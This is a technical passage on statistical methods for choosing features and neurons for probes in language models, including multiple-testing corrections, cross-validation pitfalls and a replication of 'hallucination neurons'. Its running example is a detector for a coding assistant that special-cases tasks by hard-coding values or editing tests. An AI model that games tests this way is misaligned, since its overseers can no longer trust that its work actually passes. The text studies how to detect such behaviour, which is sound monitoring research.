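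The second method, optimal sparse probing, searches for the best classifier that uses at most $k$ neurons and, given enough time, can prove that its result is optimal. Gurnee and colleagues also propose adaptive thresholding, which needs less compute. It trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those and repeats until few are left.

One study tested the scoring methods on more than 100 properties of text, such as its programming language or the tense of a verb, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each method, the study trained a new probe on the selected neurons and measured the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on held-out text.

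| Selection method | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

Joint selection had no advantage with one neuron and was only 1 or 2 points ahead of the mean difference with eight. But the comparison favours the mean difference, because the researchers first used it to reduce each layer to 1,024 neurons, and to 50 for optimal sparse probing. This step could have removed neurons that matter only in combination. Optimal sparse probing was also limited to one minute, and it often ran out of time before it could prove that its answer was the best.

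A small set of neurons isn't always enough to separate two behaviours. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true from false factual statements, sparse probes did badly. Accuracy rose until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Detecting special-casing could also require many neurons, rather than the few needed to identify a programming language.

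Morise uses greedy selection, which adds one feature at a time. His aim is to choose features for a steering vector that brings the firing frequencies of one set of texts closer to those of a target set. If $z$ lists the strengths of the chosen features, he approximates the change in the total Jensen-Shannon score between the two sets by

$$\tilde J(z) = t^\top z + \tfrac{1}{2}z^\top Q z,$$

and looks for the lowest value. The entries of $t$ describe the effect of each feature alone, and the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ describe how pairs of features interact. Let $S$ be the features chosen so far and $z_S^*$ their best strengths. Adding feature $j$ lowers the total by

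$$\frac{e_j^2}{2q_j}, \qquad e_j = t_j + Q_{jS}\,z_S^*, \qquad q_j = Q_{jj} - Q_{jS}Q_{SS}^{-1}Q_{Sj},$$

as long as $q_j$ is positive. Suppose three features have $t = (-4, -4, -3)$, the diagonal entries of $Q$ are all 1, and the only interaction is 0.9 between the first two. Alone, the features would lower the total by 8, 8 and 4.5. After the first one is in, the second adds only 0.42, while the third still adds 4.5 and is chosen next. Greedy selection avoids redundant features in this way, but it can miss a pair whose members are both useless alone.

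### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often test a ranking by training a probe on its top $k$ features and measuring the probe's accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking.

They compared three rankings of the 768 coordinates in a layer of multilingual BERT, an older language model. The first, Linear, sorts neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe. The second, Gaussian, models the values with normal distributions and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves its own classifier. The third, Probeless, trains no classifier and sorts neurons by

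$$r_j = \sum_{z, z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|,$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the neuron's average on words with label $z$, such as past tense. With two labels, this is the size of the mean difference.

Antverg and Belinkov then tested the Linear and Gaussian classifiers with every ranking, each ranking in reverse, and a random ranking, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In almost half of the combinations, every proper ranking did better than the random one and every reversed ranking did worse. In the rest, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own proper ranking.

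Memorisation explains part of the Gaussian classifier's accuracy. In a control task that gave each word a random label, a classifier could succeed only by remembering words. With enough neurons, the Gaussian classifier had a smaller gap between its accuracy on the real task and on this control than the Linear classifier did, so more of its success came from memory. The Linear classifier was more accurate with Gaussian's ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. Probeless's ranking usually gave lower accuracy than both, though it did better when the researchers changed the selected neurons and looked at the model's output.

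A fair comparison of feature rankings uses the same classifier for every ranking and includes random and reversed rankings as controls. The table from Gurnee and colleagues uses the same classifier throughout and includes random neurons, but no reversed ranking.

### Do AUROC and L1 choose different neurons?

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, compared a single-feature score with joint selection for telling AI-written text from human text. For each of six text generators, they ran 7,500 texts through BERT without retraining it and recorded the activations of 768 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 9,216 neurons in total. The joint method kept the neurons with nonzero weights in an L1-penalised probe. The single-feature method kept every neuron with an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passed a strict significance test.

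Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The first three columns below are averages over 15 runs, and the last is an estimate calculated from them.

| Generator | AUROC set | L1 set | Jaccard index | Neurons in both, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 491 | 74 | 0.127 | 64 |
| GPT-2 | 86 | 85 | 0.096 | 15 |
| MPT-30B | 784 | 61 | 0.054 | 43 |
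| Mistral | 238 | 58 | 0.148 | 38 |
| LLaMA | 308 | 64 | 0.139 | 45 |
| Cohere | 38 | 72 | 0.185 | 17 |

Blicharz and Grunwald conclude from the low index that the two criteria select largely non-overlapping neurons. This is true of the sets as a whole, but the index can't be high when one set is several times larger than the other. For GPT-4, the index could not exceed 0.15 even if the AUROC set contained all 74 L1 neurons. The estimates suggest that the set contained about 64 of them.

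For four generators, most of the L1 neurons were also good separators individually. The main difference is that L1 left out hundreds of other good separators, as expected if they were redundant. For GPT-2 and Cohere, most of the L1 neurons failed the AUROC criterion, so they may have been useful mainly in combination.

Blicharz and Grunwald prefer L1 for most generators because a smaller set is easier to study. They also report how much accuracy each set preserves, but these figures are hard to interpret. They describe them as the loss from replacing all the neurons outside a set with their averages, yet the L1 figures are identical to those they report elsewhere for replacing the neurons inside the set.

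### How many features to keep

A ranking doesn't determine how many features to keep. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, picks the smallest number of top-ranked features that lets a probe reach 95% of the accuracy of a probe trained on all of them. The method looks for SAE features that represent a named object, such as a horse, inside the image generator SDXL-Turbo. A second model marks the object in each generated image, which labels each patch's activation as inside or outside the object.

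ESSI first ranks features by their share of the total activation,

$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{object}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{object}}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{others}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{others}}},$$

where the averages cover only the marked regions of images of the object and of other objects. If A, B and C were the whole SAE and special-casing were the object, their scores would be −0.084, 0.019 and 0.066. C would come first. A would come last because its share of the total falls from 96% on repair to 87% on special-casing, even though its average value rises. ESSI discards features with negative scores.

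It then searches for

$$k = \min\{k \le 64 : \text{acc}(\text{top } k) \ge 0.95 \cdot \text{acc}(\text{all})\},$$

measuring accuracy on images that the probe has not trained on. If the full probe has an accuracy of 0.96, the target is 0.912. The search tries 32 features first. If they reach the target it tries 16, then perhaps 8, and if 8 are too few it tries 12. Six or seven probes are enough to cover all 64 possibilities. If none of the sizes it tries reaches the target, it keeps the maximum.

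Halving the range like this works only if accuracy never falls as features are added. Baker acknowledges this assumption and records every size tried so that others can check it. Unbalanced classes can cause a more serious problem. If an object covers 10% of the patches and the full probe has an accuracy of 0.94, the target is 0.893. A probe that always predicts "no object" would score 0.90 and pass with a single useless feature. A developer with equal numbers of special cases and repairs wouldn't have this problem, but if the numbers are unequal, AUROC or balanced accuracy would be a better criterion.

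The ranking and the stopping rule also use different contrasts. The ranking compares horses with other objects, while the probe compares horses with the background of the same images. A feature that responds to animals in general could therefore help the probe a lot but rank low.

Selecting features with ESSI took about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per object, roughly 9,000 times fewer than with SAeUron, an earlier method that generates images to test different settings. Baker's versions of adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing took almost the same number of operations as ESSI. Most of the reduction therefore comes from using stored activations instead of generating new images, and little comes from the 95% rule.

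### Selecting against a background dataset

All the scores so far measure how well features separate two classes. Sometimes we want to know how the examples within one class differ. *Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting* (Weinberger, Covert and Lee, 2023) gives the example of cancer patients, who differ in the type of their disease but also in age and ancestry. Healthy people differ only in age and ancestry, so they can serve as background data. The goal is to find a few features, such as genes, that capture the variation found only in the patients, without using labels for the types of disease.

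Their method, contrastive feature selection, has two stages:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress the background examples into a short vector $b = g(x)$ and reconstruct them from it. This vector summarises the uninteresting variation.
2. With $g$ fixed, the method chooses a set $S$ of $k$ features and trains a network $f$ to reconstruct the full target examples from $b$ and the chosen features:

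$$\min_{f,\;|S| = k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{target}} \left\lVert f(b, x_S) - x \right\rVert^2.$$

Since $b$ already accounts for the background variation, the chosen features are most useful if they capture the variation it misses. The selection stage multiplies each feature's value by a gate between 0 and 1 and penalises open gates. Training both stages together works less well because $b$ can then absorb some of the interesting variation, leaving less for the chosen features.

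For the coding assistant, repairs could be the background and special-casing patches the target. Suppose half of the target patches hard-code a year and half edit the tests. One feature is 1 on every target patch and 0 on every repair, so its AUROC is 1. A second feature is 1 for hard-coding, −1 for editing the tests and 0 for repairs. Its mean difference is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, so ranking by either measure would discard it. Contrastive feature selection would choose the second feature rather than the first, because $f$ trains only on target patches and can fill in a constant 1 for the first feature without receiving its value.

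Weinberger and colleagues tested contrastive feature selection on handwritten digits hidden under images of grass twice as strong as the digits, with plain grass as the background dataset. The method chose 20 pixels near the centre, where the digits vary. Two supervised methods trained to separate digit images from plain grass chose less useful pixels, since a pixel can help detect a digit without helping identify which one it is. A classifier identified the digits more accurately from the pixels chosen by contrastive feature selection.

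The method also outperformed four existing methods on biological data from mice, intestinal cells, leukaemia patients and a gene-knockout experiment. None of these comparisons involved a language model. The supporting theory assumes that the interesting and uninteresting variation are nearly independent. If hard-coded patches were always short and edited tests always long, $b$ could capture the difference between them through length, and the method might no longer select the feature that represents that difference directly.

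## What goes wrong when there are far more features than examples?

A feature's measured score is its true score plus an error from having a limited number of examples. This error is usually tolerable for one feature chosen in advance. But an SAE has tens of thousands of features, and ranking them by measured score moves those with the largest positive errors towards the top.

### Chance winners

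Suppose an SAE has 65,536 independent, normally distributed features, none of them related to special-casing. A researcher tests each one for a difference between special-casing and repair at the usual 5% significance level. Each feature has a one in twenty chance of passing, so about 3,277 pass by chance.

With $n$ patches per class, the measured $d'$ of a useless feature has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.2 for 50 patches. Among 65,536 useless features, the most extreme $d'$ typically lies a little over 4.3 standard errors from zero, so with 50 patches per class it reaches roughly 0.87 by luck, or an AUROC of 0.73. About 900 useless features have a $d'$ beyond 0.5 in either direction, so a real feature with a $d'$ of 0.5 is hard to find among them. With 5,000 patches per class, the most extreme useless feature typically reaches only 0.087.

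*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper produces the same effect with a BERT model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Several of the main directions of variation in its layers correlate with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the 5% significance level.

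The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 65,536 features the new level is about 0.0000008, and with 50 patches per class a feature must have a measured $d'$ of at least about 1.06 to pass. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it would usually miss a feature whose true $d'$ is 0.8.

A milder correction, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of useless features among those selected. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

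$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{qk}{m},$$

and keeps the first $k$ features. If 100 real features pass easily and $q$ is 10%, the required $d'$ drops to about 0.78, and about 11 useless features get in as well.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method that takes correlations between features into account. It pairs each feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the labels. An L1-penalised probe trains on the features and knockoffs together, and each feature's score is

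$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many useless features have strongly positive ones. The method keeps the features with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

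$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

With $q$ at 10%, this method selected 129 of 512 SAE features as informative about the sentiment of film reviews in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The SAE had 32,768 features, but the method needs more examples than features and Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences, so he first discarded all but the 512 features with the highest average activation. The third-best feature in the final list fires on only about 5% of sentences, which suggests that this first step may have discarded other rare but useful features.

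The guarantee also assumes the features are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for features that are usually zero. It limits only the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false. A feature can fail the test because its signal is weak, so the test does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal.

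### Perfect separation of random labels

A straight line can separate three points in a plane into two classes however they are labelled, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. With four points, no three of them on one line, it can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class, as in the earlier example where neither the task nor the patch alone determined whether the patch was right.

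Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the general count. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and assume that they are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a flat surface through the origin can separate is

$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

A probe with an adjustable threshold can also use surfaces that do not pass through the origin. This is equivalent to having one more dimension, so $d + 1$ replaces $d$ in the formula, which gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 for four points in a plane.

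Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version of the proof, which adds one point at a time:

1. Take a labelling of the first $N$ points that some surface separates while passing exactly through the new point. Tilting the surface slightly puts the new point on either side, so this labelling gives rise to two.
2. Any other separable labelling of the first $N$ points gives rise to only one.
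3. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(N, d-1)$ labellings of the kind in step 1.
4. Therefore $C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)$. Starting from $C(1, d) = 2$ and applying this repeatedly gives the sum.

A probe with a threshold can separate all $2^N$ labellings of $N$ points with $d$ features if $N$ is at most $d + 1$. With 200 patches and 4,096 neurons, a probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy even if the special-casing labels were assigned at random. It could still do so for half of all random labellings of 8,194 patches, which is twice the number of weights it can adjust. The separable fraction drops sharply around this point, from nearly all random labellings at 7,500 patches to almost none at 9,000.

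Cover also considers what happens to a new example. If we add one patch to the 200, the probe can still separate all 201, whichever label the new patch gets. Two probes can therefore fit the training data perfectly, yet one classifies the new patch as special-casing and the other as repair. With random labels, even three examples per dimension would leave about half of all new points ambiguous in this way.

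Real labels are not random. Examples of one class tend to cluster, and training tends to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes. Both help in practice, but Cover leaves them out. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, from a website on pattern recognition, similarly objects that the theory treats all labellings as equally probable. A probe trained on 200 patches may therefore work well on new ones, but its training accuracy is not evidence that it will.

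### Shuffled labels and control tasks

One way to check a probe is to shuffle the training labels, train it again and test it on examples with their true labels. If the original probe found a real association, accuracy should drop to chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applied this check to probes that predict whether a model's answers to medical questions are correct, using four models and four styles of writing. With real labels, AUROCs were 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. The best of many layers can score well by chance, so a researcher who reports it should compare it with the best layer under shuffled labels. For the same reason, the researcher has to rerun every step that uses the labels, including feature selection,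 after the shuffle.

Shuffling the labels can't establish the paper's conclusion that its probe detects correctness and not spurious structure. If correct answers tended to be shorter, a probe for length would also score well with real labels and drop to chance with shuffled ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the control more narrowly, as a check on the association between labels and representations. To look for shortcuts, that paper also leaves entire types of scenario out of training and compares the probe with one that uses only word-based features.

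Control tasks, such as the random word labels that Antverg and Belinkov used, address a different possibility, that the probe is powerful enough to learn almost anything. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in 2019. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives their measure of the result:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe that is 90% accurate on verb tense and 85% accurate on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 90% accuracy is weak evidence of how the model represents tense.

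Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for two tasks because word identity is easy to read from the activations, which made the control easier than the real task. For tasks about word sequences, the test set contained only sequences absent from training. The control probe couldn't predict their random labels and scored below zero, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. A control for special-casing could give each coding task a random label and test the probe on other patches for the same tasks. This would measure how well the probe memorises tasks.

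A third control replaces the model with one that has the same architecture but random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe on a random BERT predicted sentiment somewhat better than chance on held-out sentences, presumably because even random layers pass on some information about which words a sentence contains. Multiple-testing correction removes the weak correlations in that experiment. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

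### Noise accumulation

A classifier can also fail because it uses too many features, even when it estimates each of them quite accurately. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules*, study the independence rule, which weights each feature by its measured mean difference divided by its variance and ignores correlations. They describe the problem with four quantities:

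- $p$ is the number of features.
- $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of examples in the two classes, and $n$ is their total.
- $C_p$ is the minimum total signal, where the total signal is the sum of the squared $d'$ values of all features.
- $b_0$ is the maximum for the largest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix, which is 1 for independent features.

Theorem 1 concerns normally distributed data where $p$ grows faster than $n$, $\log p$ grows more slowly than $n$, and $C_p$ is small compared with $p/n$ but large compared with $1/n$. If $C_p\sqrt{n_1 n_2/(pn)}$ approaches a constant $C_0$, then the error rate in the worst case approaches

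$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{C_0}{2\sqrt{b_0}}\right).$$

When $C_0$ is 0, this is 1/2, the same as guessing. With a fixed number of examples, the total signal has to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{p}$ to avoid this, and useless features add nothing to it.

For a numerical example, suppose that the true mean difference between special-casing and repair has length 2, that all features have independent noise with variance 1, and that the classifier projects onto the difference of means measured from 50 patches per class. Also suppose that it knows the correct threshold. Each coordinate of the measured difference then has an error variance of 2/50 = 0.04. Over $p$ features these errors add up to $0.04p$, compared with a squared signal of $2^2 = 4$, and the accuracy is approximately

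$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{2\sqrt{4 + 0.04p}}\right).$$

In the table, ten features carry the whole signal and the rest are useless.

| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 83% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 4,096 | 56% |
| 65,536 | 52% |

With the true direction, accuracy would be 84%. Getting back to 83% with all 65,536 features would take about 330,000 patches per class.

The result is very different if the signal is spread out, for example if each of 4,096 neurons has a $d'$ of 0.1. No ranking could find these neurons with 50 patches per class, since the standard error is 0.2, but their total signal is about 41 and the difference of means is 92% accurate. This may partly explain why *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* could build a working direction from only 16 pairs. Although feature selection helps when a few features carry most of the signal, it can do harm when thousands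 share it.

Fan and Fan also prove that, under mild conditions, a classifier that projects onto a random direction is almost no better than guessing. In their simulation, such classifiers had an average error of 49.9%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses random directions as a control. For six models, they had AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer, while the trained direction reached 0.7 or more. The random directions would average 0.5 however different the two classes were, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative, but we should also expect it from the theorem. The test prompts for the two classes came from different datasets, so a direction that distinguished the datasets would also have beaten the random ones.

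### What selection by t-test restores

Fan and Fan's remedy is to rank the features by the size of their t statistics and apply the independence rule only to the top ones. Their Theorem 3 gives conditions under which some threshold separates all useful features from all useless ones, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of examples grows:

- Only some of the features differ in mean between the classes.
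- The noise rarely takes extreme values, and no variance is close to zero.
- For some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1/3, the logarithm of the number of useless features grows more slowly than $n^\gamma$.
- The smallest useful difference, relative to the noise, shrinks more slowly than $n^{-\gamma}$. (The number of useful features must also not grow too fast.)

The theorem thus allows the number of features to grow almost exponentially with a power of $n$, provided that none of the useful differences is too faint. But it describes the limit of large $n$, and 50 patches per class can be far from that limit. If the ten useful features in the example share the signal equally, each has a $d'$ of 0.63 and an expected t statistic of 3.2. About half of them will exceed 3.2, along with roughly 140 useless features. With 500 patches per class, the expected t statistic rises to 10, far above the highest value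 among the useless features.

Selection worked well in Fan and Fan's simulation, which had 4,500 features, about 90 of them useful, and 30 training examples per class. A few of the useful features had strong signals. The error was 25.2% with all features and 1.3% with the best number of top-ranked features. It would have been 0.2% if the features had been ranked in their true order. With a formula that estimates the best number from the data, the average was about 30 features and the error was 1.5%. Fan and Fan use fewer features than the t-test might detect, because a feature with a real but weak signal can add more noise than signal.

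### Selection inside cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates accuracy on new examples. It splits the examples into, say, ten folds, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every fold has been the test set once. The estimate is wrong if the researcher selects features before splitting. Suppose the researcher ranks the 65,536 useless features on all 100 patches, keeps the top 20, and cross-validates a difference-of-means classifier on those. The classifier will appear to be about 95% accurate, although its true accuracy is 50%, because the researcher used the held-out patches to choose the features and so favoured features that happen to fit them.

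Gene researchers ran into this problem early because they often had thousands of genes and a few dozen patients. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* mentions an experiment in which this mistake produced perfect classification of completely fake data. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* describes the correct procedure:

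1. Set one fold aside.
2. Rank the features using only the other nine folds.
3. Train on the top-ranked features and predict the labels in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for all ten folds and average the errors.

A smaller bias remains if the researcher then tries several numbers of features and reports the best accuracy. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* points out that choosing the best subset is part of training, so the final score must come from examples not used for that choice. Nested cross-validation avoids this bias by making all such choices in a second cross-validation within each training set.

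All patches for a function, including both patches in a contrastive pair, should be in the same fold. Otherwise the classifier can benefit from having been trained on the same task.

Even when done correctly, this procedure measures only the accuracy of the selection method as a whole. Each fold can produce a different list of features, so the average accuracy doesn't validate any one list.

### Why rankings change between samples

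The ranking of correlated features often changes from sample to sample. Suppose two features have true $d'$ values of 1.00 and 0.95 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class. With 50 patches per class, the weaker one ranks higher in about 30% of samples.

Features can also appear correlated by accident. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, simulated independent features with only 50 examples. The largest correlation between a given feature and the others was typically about 0.46 with 1,000 features and about 0.53 with 10,000. A combination of a few useless features can correlate with a useful one even more strongly, so a method that selects features jointly may choose them instead.

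### The hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a very small set of neurons, which they called H-neurons, predicts and influences hallucination (answers that the facts don't support). In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two related open models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches).

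Cavus and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times and kept only the questions it got right all ten times or not at all. For each of the model's 348,160 neurons, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output on the answer tokens and on the other tokens. They then trained an L1-penalised probe on these measurements and counted every neuron with a nonzero weight as an H-neuron.

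The probes used between 2 and 9 neurons. For Gemma, their AUROCs on held-out questions were 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's were slightly lower. Cavus and colleagues say that the TriviaQA and BioASQ results exceed the original ones, but they compare gains in AUROC with gains in accuracy, which are different measures.

They then ran five diagnostics to test whether these particular neurons are special. The first three used a repeat of the TriviaQA run, which selected 10 neurons instead of 9.

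| Diagnostic | Sign of a problem | Result for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | More than about 30% of selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with an unselected one | 19 of 22 neurons (86%) |
| Stability when the examples are resampled | Mean Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45 |
| Agreement between L1 and L2 penalties | Less than 50% of the L1 neurons are also at the top of the L2 ranking | 10%, 25% and 0% |
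| Comparison with random neurons from the same layers | No fixed threshold | Suppressing H-neurons lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, random ones by 1.4 (TriviaQA only) |
| Overlap between datasets and models | Mean Jaccard index at or near zero | 0.286, 0.077 and 0 between pairs of datasets |

For the second diagnostic, they selected neurons using each of five bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random with replacement from the training examples. A Jaccard index of 0.47 means that two lists of ten neurons share about six. The third diagnostic compares L1 and L2 penalties. An L2 penalty, which is based on squared weights, spreads weight over correlated neurons, while L1 tends to pick one of them. Low agreement between the two selections therefore suggests that L1 chose somewhat arbitrarily from groups of similar neurons.

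In the fifth diagnostic, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Gemma on TriviaQA and MedGemma on BioASQ shared three. Random selection from 348,160 neurons would almost never produce such overlaps, so the lists of selected neurons aren't arbitrary. But no neuron appeared for all three datasets. The probes were more stable than the lists. A probe trained on one dataset scored above chance on each of the others, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868.

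Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons do predict hallucination but that many others could have taken their place. The first three diagnostics support this fairly well. They acknowledge that their thresholds are rules of thumb, and five bootstrap samples are few for a list of only four neurons. They also don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have a highly correlated partner. If most do, we can learn little about the H-neurons in particular from the 86%.

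The evidence that H-neurons have a causal effect is weaker than the paper suggests. On TriviaQA, suppressing them reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, but suppressing random neurons reduced it to 48.2%, only one percentage point less. The drop for the H-neurons was statistically significant, but the test compared it with no suppression instead of with suppressing random neurons. For MedGemma on BioASQ, suppressing the H-neurons reduced accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%. Doubling the H-neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both cases. It would be odd for both suppression and doubling to lower accuracy if all the selected neurons promoted hallucination, but some may promote correct answers, since the selection included any neuron with a nonzero weight.

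### Resampling and shrinkage

Resampling can also be part of the selection. *Enhancing Interpretability of Gene Signatures with Prior Biological Knowledge* selects genes separately in each outer split of a nested cross-validation and keeps those that appear in at least a given number of the lists. This tends to remove features that look useful only by chance, because their apparent usefulness depends on particular examples. But the splits share most of their examples, so a feature that looks very useful by chance can still be kept. The procedure can also discard a real signal. If three near-copies of a feature each appear in a third of the lists, none of them passes a 50% cutoff, even though every list contains one of them. Grouping correlated features first and counting how often each group is selected avoids this, but the result no longer identifies a single neuron.

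Shrinkage moves estimates towards zero. One common form reduces the size of each measured $d'$ by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With an amount of 0.6, the luckiest useless feature falls from 0.87 to 0.27, a strong feature falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and a real feature at 0.5 falls to zero. This limits noise accumulation, but it also underestimates the strong features and requires choosing the amount. Nearest shrunken centroids uses this kind of shrinkage. In Fan and Fan's simulation, it had an average error of 2.2%, compared with 1.5% for their own method, and it occasionally kept a very large number of features.

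An L2 penalty shrinks weights but doesn't set any to zero, so it doesn't select features. It does make the probe more stable by giving nearly identical features similar weights. The elastic net combines L1 and L2 penalties, so it tends to keep or drop correlated features together.

### Why a confound survives all of this

Suppose special-casing patches are longer than repairs in every dataset the developer collects, and a length feature has a $d'$ of 1.5. With 50 patches per class, its t statistic is 7.5, well above the Bonferroni threshold of about 5.3. When cross-validation is done correctly, a classifier that uses only this feature is about 77% accurate, and its accuracy drops to chance when the labels are shuffled. The feature ranks near the top in almost every bootstrap sample, and it is still among the strongest after shrinkage. With 5,000 patches per class, the t statistic rises to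 75.

These methods all test, in some way, whether an association would reappear in new examples collected the same way, and the association with length would reappear. In the earlier formula, the mean difference is $b + k$ plus a random remainder. The methods reduce or account for the remainder, but they don't distinguish the behaviour $b$ from the confound $k$.

Careful feature selection may help little when the test examples come from a different source than the training examples. On prostate cancer data, Fan and Fan's method chose 2 of about 12,600 genes and made 10 errors on the 102 training samples. The test samples, 25 tumours and 9 normal, came from a different experiment. Fan and Fan's method and nearest shrunken centroids each made 9 errors on them, as many as a rule that calls every sample a tumour.

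## Does a feature that separates two behaviours also control them?

A feature can separate special-casing from repair because it helps to produce the special case, or because it responds to one already in the text. Suppose a feature's activation rises whenever the model has just processed a line that compares the year with 1900. The activation is high in special-casing patches and low in repairs, so the feature ranks well on every score described so far. But if the later layers don't use the feature to compute the next token, lowering its activation won't change the patch.

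Let $o$ be the log-odds that the model goes on to write a special case instead of a repair. Let $g$ be the gradient of $o$, the vector that lists how much $o$ changes per unit change in each number of the activation. A small step of length $s$ along a unit vector $v$ then changes the log-odds by

$$\Delta o \approx s\, g \cdot v.$$

The formula for $d'$ does not include the gradient $g$. In the toy model, $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ separates the two behaviours perfectly. If $g = (0, 0, 1)$, steering with $s = -5$ lowers the log-odds by 4, which divides the odds by about 55. If $g = (0.8, 0, -0.6)$, then $g \cdot v = 0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, and the same steering leaves the log-odds unchanged.

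### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately for SAE features. They first use the logit lens to get a list of tokens for each feature. The logit lens normalises the feature's decoder column and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the feature's list, $\ell$.

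The input score measures whether the feature responds to the tokens on its list. For 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active, they record the token where it peaks. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score measures whether the feature makes the model write those tokens. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", while the researchers raise the feature by ten times the largest SAE activation. Among the listed tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token. With rank $r$, probability $p$ and vocabulary size $|V|$, they compute

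$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

The rank rarely changes the score much. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a rank of 1,000 gives a factor of 0.99, so the score is roughly the probability of the best listed token. The unsteered term is close to zero for a neutral prompt, so one run of the model is enough. That run takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, or about 27 hours for an SAE with 16,000 features.

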